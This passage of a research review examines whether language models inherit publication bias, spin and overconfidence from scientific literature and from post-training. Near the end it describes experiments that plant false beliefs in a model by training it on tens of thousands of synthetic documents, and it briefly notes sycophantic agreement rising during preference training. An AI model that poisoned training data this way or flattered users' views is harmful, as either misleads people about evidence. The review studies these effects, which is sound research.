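Recall would complicate Lee's test in two ways. If a model correctly remembers which trials failed, its forecasts will not reveal any bias toward predicting success. But if it remembers a null trial from an abstract that called the drug "at least as effective", it may report that the trial succeeded. Researchers would have to distinguish this inherited spin from a general expectation that trials succeed.

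Researchers could reduce leakage by choosing trials that ended after the model's training cutoff, taking each trial's design from the first version of its registry record, and asking the model to identify each trial. Choosing trials by the date their results were posted is not enough. Claude identified 66 percent of the trials with results posted from 2025 on, because those trials had finished before its training cutoff.

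### Predicted effect sizes

The largest early test of effect sizes was *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which covered 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. Recall probably does not explain this, since *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a similarly high correlation for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. Correlations with field experiments were low.

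Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation, so it says nothing about exaggeration. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons from the same 70-experiment archive. In 60 percent of them the human result was not statistically significant, so the archive includes many of the null results that journals tend to leave out. They scored the predictions with

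skill = 1 − Σ(*p* − *h*)² / Σ*h*²

where *p* is the predicted effect and *h* the effect in people. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting no effect every time. GPT-4's raw predictions scored 0.10. When Shao and colleagues multiplied them by a constant estimated from the other experiments, the score rose to 0.66.

These two scores imply that the constant was about 0.5. Part of that reduction corrects for random error in the predictions, but the typical raw prediction was still about 1.6 times the size of the typical observed effect. The scores would also fit predictions about 13 times too small, but GPT-4 matched too many sizeable effects for that to be the case. GPT-4 therefore exaggerated the effects, as the inheritance explanation predicts.

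Other simulations with older models exaggerated more. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared simulated and real participants in five experiments. Simulations based only on demographic details overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects, but most of its effect sizes were above the original confidence intervals. According to Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 also produced significant effects in many cases where the original result was not significant.

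Some of this exaggeration may be a statistical artefact. Researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups. Suppose a message raises people's average rating by 0.5 points and the spread is 1. Then d is 0.5. If simulated people also shift by 0.5 points but answer so uniformly that the spread is 0.1, d is 5, so the model appears to exaggerate the effect tenfold even though it predicted the right change in ratings.

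In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) found this problem in four older models, including GPT-4o. At low temperatures, where a model's answers vary little, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4 and one reached 21.6. No effect in the human project they used for comparison exceeded 2. The estimates usually shrank as the temperature rose. The same problem cannot explain the exaggeration in the 70-experiment archive, because Shao and colleagues divided both the predicted and the actual effects by the spread of the human answers.

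In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found large errors in both directions. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages. Their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with just over 4 for simple regression models. These averages use absolute errors, so they don't show direction, but a closer analysis of three messages found that the models overestimated some effects on attitudes and underestimated one message's effect on behaviour.

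Li and Ji trace part of the problem to how the models connect beliefs with actions. Belief in climate change correlated with effort on an environmental task at only 0.11 in the human data, but at 0.39 in one model's simulated data. A model that links beliefs too closely to actions can overestimate a message's effect on behaviour even if it learned nothing from publication bias.

In a similar test, Shao and colleagues had a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulate two experiments that told people how many others supported climate action or shared their views. They found no overestimation of the average effects, and their intervals ruled out any larger than 0.08 standard deviations. The messages shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated beliefs by 0.065, a comparison they singled out only after seeing the data. The model recognised one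 of the experiments every time they asked, but it could not recall the published figure used in the message.

Researchers can also ask a model to predict the effect directly instead of simulating participants. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting zero.

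Vivalt also fitted lines to the forecasts and results, where a slope of 1 means the forecasts have the right scale. The slopes were 0.86 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The comparable constant for GPT-4 was about 0.5, though it comes from different kinds of studies. The newer models' forecasts therefore show little of the exaggeration in GPT-4's.

The forecasts could still have a small upward bias, since adding the same amount to every forecast would not change the slope. The results also come only from papers that researchers chose to release. If teams with null results were slower to write them up, a model that generally overestimates effects could still match the released papers.

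### Predicting whether there is an effect

BrainBench, a 2024 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, was an early test of whether models can predict scientific results. The model received two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. This test cannot reveal a bias towards positive results when both versions report an effect, for example if one reports more activity in a brain region and the other less. The bias would make the model rate both versions as more plausible, so it would not affect the choice.

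Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built on this idea in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals and had the model choose between each real conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. Adding the "no relationship" option makes it possible to measure whether the model favors one kind of answer. GPT-4o was right 78 percent of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

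Chen and colleagues report how often the models were right but not which wrong option they chose. Their models got 71 percent of the conclusions right almost every time and 18 percent wrong almost every time. If most of the consistent errors replaced a null result with an effect, that would be evidence that the models are biased towards finding effects. Because the sample comes from journals that favour positive findings, even a model that never chose "no relationship" might score well.

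Chen and colleagues argue that recall did not drive the results, because accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. This is weak evidence, since economists often circulate their findings long before a journal publishes them. Vivalt searched for early disclosures and excluded the affected papers.

In a replication forecast, a model predicts whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. A model that relies too much on the literature should predict too many successes. Saynova and colleagues had models simulate 14 studies that a large project had repeated with people, 9 of them successfully, and the models produced too few successes. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B never supported a finding that had failed to replicate, but it missed half of the usable ones that had replicated.

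Uniform answers may again be responsible. Saynova and colleagues counted a study as a failed replication when every simulated participant gave the same answer, because they could not calculate an effect. Lack of variety can therefore make a model look too sceptical, although it can also produce enormous effects that make the model look too credulous.

Human forecasters tend to overestimate how often findings replicate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict whether 28 classic psychology findings would replicate. Survey answers implied that 65 percent would and betting prices implied 70 percent, but only 57 percent did. With 28 studies, chance could explain a gap of that size. However, the paper also cites pooled data from earlier projects, in which forecasters overestimated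 the replication rate by 12 to 14 percentage points. If a model overestimated replication by a similar amount, its predictions would be no more biased in favour of published findings than those of these forecasters, who had access to the original articles.

Two recent models were too pessimistic in a biology test. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the probability that statements such as "drug D downregulates gene G in cell line C" were true. Half of the statements were true, but the models' average estimate was below 50%. The prompts usually included results from related experiments, so this was only partly a test of memory.

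The models' pessimism may have been reasonable outside the test, where a low starting probability is right if most drugs do not affect most genes. Igoe and colleagues had to balance their data because true and false hypotheses were not equally common in the original datasets. Telling the models to start from 50 percent modestly improved their calibration. These models do not treat every hypothesis as true, whatever they learned from journals.

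### What could cause a lean

GPT-4's exaggerated predictions for the 70-experiment archive are the best evidence here for inherited publication bias. The archive contains many null results, yet GPT-4 predicted larger effects than researchers found, and the uniformity of its answers does not explain the excess. But the experiment does not show why GPT-4 overestimated the effects, and newer models exaggerate much less in the available tests. Their developers presumably still train them on a literature with few null results, so either the newer models have learned to correct for publication bias or it was never the main cause.

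The pessimistic forecasts are weaker evidence against inheritance than they seem, because publication bias may have little influence on them. Journals rarely report whether a trial had trouble recruiting, and the biology test used large datasets that cover many drugs and genes at once. Publication bias should matter more for questions such as whether a new drug beats placebo, which Lee proposes to ask.

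Post-training could make models lean towards optimism about experiments even if journals had no spin. Nearly all the models in these studies were assistants, and raters may have rewarded them for hopeful answers. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes in general, so optimism about experiments might be part of a wider tendency. Igoe and colleagues rewarded an open model for accurate probabilities, and its average forecast moved close to the true rate of 50 percent. This shows that further training can reduce a lean, but not that post-training caused it.

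The prompt is another possible cause. Researchers register studies of ideas they consider promising, and a drug usually reaches phase 3 only after encouraging earlier results, so a detailed plan to test a drug is some evidence that the trial will succeed. The stated hypothesis may also bias the model toward answering that the study confirmed it.

Changing the prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Li and Ji added answers from six similar real people to each prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

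Researchers could test the prompt's influence by giving a model three versions of the same trial plan: one with the original hypothesis, one that predicts no benefit, and one with no hypothesis. If the forecast follows the stated hypothesis, the prompt is at least partly responsible. If the forecasts are too optimistic in all three versions, the model's training is the more likely cause, though the test would not show whether the optimism came from the journals or the raters.

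## Comparisons of the same model before and after further training

Two versions of the same model are easier to compare than assistants from different companies because they differ in fewer ways. Researchers have compared general models with versions given extra training on science, and base models with the assistants built from them.

### Models with extra training on science

Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked 18 models to write 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts, 500 from each of five broad fields. Seven of the models were science-tuned versions of general models also in the set. They report that the science-tuned models sounded more certain, as measured by Pei and Jurgens's 1-to-6 certainty scores, but were less confident internally, as measured by the log-probabilities of their own words. They attribute this to the models learning the assertive style of scientific papers without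 the knowledge behind it. If so, the models would be inheriting overstatement as a general style rather than as spin on particular topics.

The difference in wording is very small. The median score was 4.869 for the science-tuned models and 4.837 for the general ones, with a Cohen's d of 0.15. At that effect size, a random paragraph from a science-tuned model would sound more certain than one from a general model only about 54 percent of the time. The general group also includes two Llama 2 chat models outside the seven pairs. Both used relatively cautious language and gave high probabilities to their own words, so including them makes both parts of the reported pattern look stronger.

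The table compares each science-tuned model with its own parent. The last column converts the log-probabilities into a typical probability per token.

| Science-tuned model | Expressed certainty, parent → tuned | Probability per token, parent → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 4.812 → 4.854 | 85% → 80% |
| SciTulu 70B | 4.826 → 4.839 | 82% → 85% |
| S1-Base 8B | 4.892 → 4.940 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base 32B | 4.877 → 4.898 | 86% → 90% |
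| OpenScholar 8B | 4.821 → 4.820 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 4.845 → 4.806 | 89% → 85% |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 4.860 → 4.845 | 89% → 91% |

Expressed certainty rose in the SciTulu and S1-Base models, fell in both SciLitLLM models and did not change in OpenScholar. Across the seven pairs, expressed certainty rose by about 0.01 points on average. Internal confidence fell in four pairs and rose in three. Only SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B showed both a rise in expressed certainty and a fall in internal confidence.

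The developers used very different training methods, so these changes cannot be attributed to scientific text. S1-Base learned from 170 million scientific papers and then from worked examples of scientific reasoning. SciLitLLM learned from textbooks, journals and general web text, followed by more than three million example instructions and answers, most of them from a general collection. SciTulu had no extra pretraining on papers, only examples of scientific tasks mixed with general ones. OpenScholar learned from synthetic examples and normally looks up papers before it answers. If assertive prose in papers were the main cause, SciLitLLM should have become more assertive and SciTulu might not have. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the differences in training.

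They concede that their two measures are unvalidated proxies for overclaiming. In the prompt, they asked the models for facts that match the current scientific consensus and told them not to mention specific studies, which makes the results even harder to interpret. Confident wording is often right for such facts, so a higher certainty score doesn't necessarily mean more overstatement.

A rise in certainty is more worrying if accuracy also falls. In an automated check of whether claims were supported, five of the seven science-tuned models had median scores 3 to 8 percentage points lower than those of their parent models. The five included both S1-Base models, which also sounded slightly surer than their parents. However, the check's results matched human annotators' judgments barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.05).

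Two other comparisons suggest that extra medical training does not make models more careful. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it tuned for medicine. UltraMedical was less accurate on both tasks and more often wrong when it was confident. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), BioMistral and two other biomedical models were worse than their general counterparts at judging how well articles reported trials. Neither paper measured spin directly, but one might have expected models trained on more trial reports to be better at finding what the reports leave out.

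These pairs measure the effect of additional scientific training, since the general parent models' pretraining data presumably already included many abstracts. If a model learns an assertive style from its first million papers, the next million may add almost nothing. The small changes in wording therefore do not show that scientific text has little influence.

### Confidence in base models and assistants

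The effect of post-training on confidence is larger and more consistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their post-trained versions. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers measured the models' confidence by the probabilities they gave the four options.

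Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but made calibration worse in all six pairs. Expected calibration error was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.08 to 0.38 after post-training. The chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, raised the error by about 0.03 more on average. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports the same pattern in three pairs, with confidence rising each time and accuracy changing little.

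Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the post-trained models the same answer both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. A user who asks an assistant whether it has overstated a finding may therefore get too favourable an answer.

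*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether small, older models could place concluding sentences from medical abstracts on the four-level scale that runs from no relation to a direct cause. Two of the base models, Pythia 7B and 12B, have instruction-tuned versions called Dolly, which were trained on example requests and answers. All four models were right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was higher in the Dolly versions. It rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for the 7B pair and from 0.15 to 0.56 for the 12B pair.

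Pythia spread its probability almost evenly over the four options, so its confidence and accuracy were both low. Its low error therefore does not reflect any skill. Dolly was just as inaccurate but far more confident. Dolly was tuned only on example answers, so a model can become overconfident without raters who reward confidence.

The same experiment tested whether models classified sentences more accurately when those sentences had appeared in their pretraining data. Half of the sentences came from abstracts in the models' training corpus and half from abstracts published after the corpus was collected. Accuracy on the two halves differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training on these abstracts had not taught the models to distinguish "causes" from "may cause". The models might still repeat spun claims, because a model can repeat a sentence without being able to classify it.

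Post-training may hide a model's internal signals of uncertainty without removing them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in base models that track confidence. In all three model families tested, adding or subtracting these patterns also changed the confidence stated by the post-trained versions. If hedges work similarly, an assistant that omits them may still have learned that the evidence is weak.

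### Do assistants lean towards good outcomes?

*OptimismBench* tries to measure whether models lean towards good or bad outcomes. It describes a situation and asks a model for the probability that things will go well. In a separate question, it asks for the probability that they will not. The score is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave a 72 percent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 20 percent chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80 percent chance of passing, so Skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which *OptimismBench* counts as pessimistic. If the model had put the chance of failing at 38 percent, Skew would have been +10, which counts as optimistic.

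Across 60 scenarios, 14 of 16 assistants had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Newer models have since replaced several of the 16.

*OptimismBench* also compares 11 base models with their chat versions. Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen pairs (by 5.6 to 16.2 points) and the one Mistral pair (by 2.8), and raised it in all four Llama pairs (by 15.2 to 40.9) and the one Gemma pair (by 53.5). Six of the base models had a positive Skew and five had a negative one, but they should all have had the same sign if pretraining on optimistic text gave every model the same lean.

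This evidence is limited because some base models often gave unusable answers. Only 58 to 63 percent of answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models were in a readable format, and only about 11 percent from the Mistral base model were. The overall result is the same without these three pairs. Four of the remaining base models had a positive Skew and four had a negative one, and the Qwen and Llama pairs still moved in opposite directions.

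There is a deeper problem with the measure. The formula can also be written as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

in which success and failure play the same role. A model that gives success 60 percent and failure 50 percent has a Skew of +10, and so does one that gives success 50 percent and failure 60 percent. A model that gives success 90 percent and failure 10 percent has a Skew of 0, however unjustified the 90 is. Skew therefore shows whether a model gives generous probabilities to whatever outcome the question names, which is not the same as expecting good outcomes.

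*OptimismBench* reports the two parts separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

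Three of the five models with a positive Skew rated failure as more likely than success on average. The paper attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both probabilities, not to optimism as such. Nobody knows the true chances in these invented scenarios, so the averages do not show that the models are pessimistic either.

The result matters for scientific questions because a user who asks how likely a drug is to work may get a higher figure than the same model would imply if asked how likely the drug is to fail. But the scenarios concern everyday matters such as exams, baking and exercise routines, and none involves a scientific finding. The result also depends on how the task is worded. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action, six of seven had a negative Skew.

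*OptimismBench* also tested a prompt warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asking it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding. The paper compares this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and concludes that about two thirds of the bias remained. But the average estimate and Skew are different quantities. If the estimates of success and failure both fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. The warning may therefore have worked better than the paper suggests, or it may simply have made the model give lower numbers.

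Three of the base models in *OptimismBench* also appear in the calibration tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, post-training raised both the calibration error and Skew. In Qwen3 4B, it raised the calibration error from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered Skew from +0.4 to −15.5. Post-training can therefore make a model more confident in its answers without making it rate the outcomes named in a question as more likely. A reward for confidence would explain the increased confidence but not the change in Skew.

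### The case against the raters

The idea that raters cause the overconfidence comes in large part from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained further with raters' preferences. Most of the prompts asked the models to say how sure they were. The first two versions used more hedges ("I think it's") than expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's"), while the third used more expressions of certainty. The chat versions of Llama 2 differed from their base models in the same way.

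Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in a public reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities, paired with replies that expressed certainty, expressed doubt or did neither. The model scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by expressions of certainty at 0.82, and scored hedges lowest, at −1.86.

The bias in the raters' own choices was much weaker. In the datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. At those rates, raters chose about 47 of every 100 hedged texts, where 50 would show no preference. They also slightly disfavoured expressions of certainty. Raters who cared only about accuracy would have produced the same pattern if the hedged texts in the rating data were wrong more often. Hedged answers were less accurate when Zhou and colleagues tested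 chat models on multiple-choice questions, with 32 percent correct, compared with 53 percent of answers that expressed certainty.

A preference for plain statements would be enough to strengthen scientific claims, because leaving out a qualification makes a claim stronger even without an expression of certainty, as in "Fulvestrant is as effective as anastrozole." In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements almost as often as on those that began with an expression of certainty, nearly 90 percent of the time in both cases.

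The penalty for doubt that Zhou and colleagues found in one reward model is common in newer ones too, at least for hedges about the speaker's own certainty. Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the raters are one of several causes. Dolly became overconfident after training on example answers. The Qwen and Llama families moved in opposite directions on Skew, so the effect of post-training must depend on how developers do it. *OptimismBench* hypothesizes that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but did not test this.

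Peters and Chin-Yee also suspected that raters caused the broad claims in models' summaries. They reasoned that a model still in development should overgeneralise less than a finished one, and pointed out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, did better than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak support, because a research preview has normally been through post-training too, and the two models differ in other ways. Comparing ChatGPT-4.5 with its own base model would have been a much better test.

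Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can compare the effects of individual stages. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such copies to study whether models agree with opinions that users state. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the effect of a stated opinion on the model's agreement rose from 19 to 42 points during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Agreeing with a user is different from overstating a study, but researchers could test for overstatement by asking the same copies closed-book questions about published trials.

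### Certainty words in the training text

Models could also learn assertive language from the text itself. Ulmer and colleagues counted words expressing certainty and doubt in samples of news articles, scientific preprints, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differed by type of text. "100 percent" was especially common in news, often in quotations from people who said they were completely sure. A model trained on all four could learn several ways of expressing certainty and use whichever suits the prompt.

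Ulmer and colleagues also examined 10,000 items from each of four public collections of example instructions and answers. In all of them except Tülu 3, expressions of certainty outnumbered hedges. An assistant could therefore learn to sound sure from its example answers, before any rater compares two replies. This fits the Dolly result, though Dolly learned from a different collection.

The counts are a poor measure of scientific overstatement. The list of certainty expressions includes "will", "fact" and "evidence", which appear in many cautious sentences. It also includes "likely" and "experts suggest that", which most scientists would call hedges. In three of the four collections, most of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous.

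### How much each stage could add

Extra training on science changed median certainty by between −0.04 and +0.05 points in the seven pairs, on a scale that spans five points. Unless the estimator misses most of the change, science-tuning has little effect on how sure a model sounds. Post-training has a much larger effect, and in GPT-3 and Llama 2 it reversed the balance between hedges and expressions of certainty. Post-training could therefore explain most of the missing hedges in an assistant's answers.

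Missing hedges are only one form of overstatement. None of these comparisons measured how well a model's claims about particular studies matched the evidence, so they can't show how much spin a base model has already learned.

Measuring pass-through before and after post-training would help show how much of a model's spin comes from the literature and how much post-training adds. Suppose a base model overstates claims by 0.1 levels where the literature is accurate and by 0.9 levels where the literature overstates by two levels. Its pass-through is (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. If the assistant built from it overstates by 0.6 and 1.4 levels, pass-through is still 0.4, but post-training has added half a level of overstatement in both cases, as a simple reward for confidence would.

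But suppose the assistant instead overstates by 0.1 levels on topics with an accurate literature and by 1.5 levels on topics with a spun one. Pass-through has then risen to 0.7, and subtracting the base model's score would attribute 0.6 levels to post-training. Yet all of the increase is on topics with a spun literature, so post-training probably made the model more likely to use spun wording that it had already learned. In that case, changing either the ratings or the journals' wording might have prevented the increase.

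## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can show when in training overstatement appears, but not which text caused it. To find that out, researchers have to control the training text. Several groups have done this with false facts and unreliable sources, though apparently not yet with spin.

### What predicting the next word teaches

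Pretraining penalises a model according to how low a probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that in some corpus the words "compared with anastrozole, fulvestrant was" continue with "at least as effective" eight times in ten and with "not more effective" the other two. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of *q* and the second 1 − *q*, its average penalty is

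−0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* is 0.8. The trial's result does not appear in the formula. If authors changed their wording and the evidence stayed the same, the best value of *q* would change with the wording.

Truth can still matter indirectly, because a model that has learned what a trial found can better predict the numbers in the trial's results section and the letters criticising it. The model may therefore learn both the result and the usual exaggeration of it.

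Next-word prediction may do little to correct a consistent error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the combined probability of the correct solution and the possible errors. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent. When the errors came from a false rule that applied to every problem of the same type, it gave the correct solution only 49 percent. Another false rule received somewhat less than half the probability, so consistency does not always protect an error. But spin resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because authors describe null results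 in a few standard ways that a model can learn to predict.

A model can also learn hedges as a convention. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained entirely on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. The model was much worse at predicting accounts of invented historical events than accounts of real ones, so it had some information about which were true. But it expressed doubt in 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model seems to have copied the formula. The two percentages come from successive snapshots of one training run, so the gap is only suggestive.

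*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reports that phrases such as "I'm sure" occur 280 times per million words in the questions in pretraining data, but only 104 times in the answers.

### Early experiments on reliable sources

A model might learn to give more weight to more accurate sources, and so discount a press release that contradicts a careful review. Two experiments from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old, tested whether this can happen.

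Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each person a random alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and wrote questions and answers about the aliases. Asked what xyz did, the correct answer would be "queen".
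2. They wrote definitions that linked aliases to names. Each definition contained one of two tags, which were random strings of six characters with no prior meaning. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag did not, so "abc" might be Socrates in the definition and somebody else in the answers.
3. They trained the model on these definitions, questions and answers.
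4. They trained it again on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All the new definitions were correct, and no questions or answers came with them.
5. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags. When the two tags had been right equally often in the earlier training, the model treated them alike.

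The researchers do not fully understand the effect. The tags may have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". To check, they trained a model on definitions that used those actual words. It absorbed the "is" definitions better when they asked who an alias was, but not when they asked about attributes such as the person's country. On some questions in the main experiment, the model absorbed definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, so it may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favor the reliable one.

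The tag counted as "reliable" because its definitions helped the model predict other training text. A journal that exaggerates could count as reliable by the same standard if reviews and news stories repeated its exaggerations.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", contradicted each other about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with TechNews in a fixed share of cases. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

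| How often TechNews was right in training | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times in four, the model gave TechNews's version nine times in ten, rather than dividing its answers in proportion to each source's record. The test covered only the recall of descriptions. When the researchers asked models to act on the more reliable description, the early results were inconclusive.

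### False facts in synthetic documents

A larger and more recent experiment suggests that a source's apparent credibility hardly matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to accept false claims, usually one at a time. The 24 claims ranged from plausible falsehoods about recent events to a new law of gravity. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

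After this training, the model usually relied on the false claims in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. This was less consistent for the false claims about gravity and other basic facts. One false claim, which comes close to spin, was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. Its approval was actually controversial, and it later left the market.

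Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of credibility by rewriting the documents to include well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no difference. Replacing technical terms with lay wording weakened the claims' effect on some tests, especially one that itself used technical language. But the lay versions were also more generic, so the loss of scientific authority may not have been the cause.

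The researchers started with poor documents that contained contradictions, vague passages and unfilled placeholders for names, then had a model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with one another or having them state the claim more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

The model typically began to accept the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By the upper end of that range, it accepted the more plausible claims at high rates, while its acceptance of the least plausible ones kept rising with more text. On most tests, the probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained close to 60 percent of the variation in how well the trained model accepted it.

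### Why credibility mattered in some experiments and not in others

In the early experiments, the training text showed which source was right, but the synthetic documents all supported the same claim, whichever institutions they named. The model therefore got no new evidence about which institutions to trust. Any tendency to trust some more than others could only have come from its original training, and that tendency may be weak.

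GPT-3 was also trained on two conflicting accounts of each chatbot, whereas Llama was trained on tens of thousands of documents that took one side of a question. Only Llama's earlier training data could contradict those documents, and it didn't cover events after it ended. A source's credibility matters less when none of the new documents disagree with it.

The simplest explanation may be the amount of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model only one short definition of each new alias, so a slight difference in trust could affect the answers. After training on 20 million tokens about a single claim, a model may accept it as fully as it ever will, whichever sources the documents cite. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop with lay wording shows that some of the tests could detect a weaker effect.

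*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains conflicting claims, models prefer those from more credible sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference. Repetition may have a different effect in training, but if the effect is similar, it would favour a spun claim that many news stories repeat over a correction that appears once.

### From false facts to spun findings

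Spun findings have the features that helped models absorb false claims. The claim that a new drug works at least as well as an old one, for example, is plausible, and later papers and news stories often repeat such claims in similar terms. Since models absorbed invented claims of this kind, they probably absorb some real ones too. But the experiments varied facts and sources, not the strength of wording, and spin differs from a false fact in ways that could affect whether models absorb it.

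A spun abstract usually contains some of the evidence against its conclusion, as the fulvestrant abstract does. The synthetic documents supported their claims throughout, so experiments with them do not show what a model learns when the numbers and the conclusion conflict. The model might learn the numbers but still repeat the conclusion, or it might use the numbers to moderate the conclusion.

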